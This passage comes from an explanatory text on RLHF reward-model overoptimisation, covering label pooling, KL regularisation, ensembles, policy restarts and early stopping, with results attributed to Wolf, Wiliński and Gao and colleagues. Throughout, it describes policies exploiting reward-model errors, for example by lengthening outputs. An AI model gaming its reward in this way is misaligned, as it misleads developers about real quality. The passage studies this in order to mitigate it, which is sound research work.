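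Human comparisons between saved policies give a more stable scale. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared its models this way, and their ratings didn't match the reward models' predictions. Scores from a frozen reward model are consistent with each other, but they can all reflect the same errors.

### How to reduce those costs

Pooling old and new labels is the best-supported remedy. Wolf and colleagues compared reward models trained on only the latest round's labels, on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, and on all labels so far. Training on all labels gave clearly higher gold scores. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest labels, so the benefit seems to come mostly from having more data. Pooling needs no extra labels, but training the reward model takes more compute with every round.

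Regularisation limits how far each update can move the reward. *ARCO* (2026), which trains a judge and a policy on the same outputs, adds a KL penalty that keeps the judge's criteria close to an anchor. For the first few epochs, the policy learns only from final outcomes, which gives the judge time to catch up before its scores count. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) instead retrains its reward model only on outputs that pass a strict check against the final answer. Wiliński and colleagues refit their classifier on every batch but give half the weight to data from the start of training.

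Ensembles are less dependable. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of all the reward models from past rounds, or took the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging was no better than using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, both methods came close to pooling all the labels. Ensembles also slow policy training, because every past reward model has to score every response.

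These remedies make frequent updates safer partly by making the reward change less. A reward model that updates at every step, but trains on a large pool of data and stays close to an anchor, may change more slowly than one that retrains monthly on new labels alone.

### Time spent on overoptimised outputs

The main objection to a fast policy is that it wastes training. Once the policy has learned what it can from the current reward model, further steps exploit the reward model's mistakes until the next refresh. In the earlier worked example this did no lasting harm, because the policy recovered as soon as the reward model was corrected, but language models don't recover as easily.

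Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to initialise the policy in each round. Going back to the original fine-tuned model was the most robust. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then the policy's outputs had lost much of their variety, which left reinforcement learning little to select from. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

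Restarting the policy each round makes a fast policy much safer, because damage from one round can't carry over to the next. But the policy also loses what it learned and has to repeat the same early progress every round.

A KL penalty only partly limits the damage within a round. It didn't prevent the growth in length that Wiliński and colleagues saw, and Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training sooner. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty of 0.0001, so a stronger one might have prevented their first-round collapse while also holding back useful changes.

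On Gao and colleagues' curve for the gold score, stopping too early loses less than stopping too late. With distance from the initial policy measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a policy that stops at half the best distance still gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that goes twice the best distance gets 61%. A developer unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early. But the reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so finding the peak requires an outside check, such as human comparisons of a few saved checkpoints.

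Overoptimised outputs can also be useful, because they show what the reward model overrates. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the second-round labels were for outputs from a policy that had overoptimised, and the reward model trained with them was more robust than the first. If labels are expensive and computing is cheap, it can make sense to let a policy overoptimise, label its outputs and then start again from an earlier checkpoint. That is harder to justify when each policy run takes weeks, or when users are already interacting with the policy.
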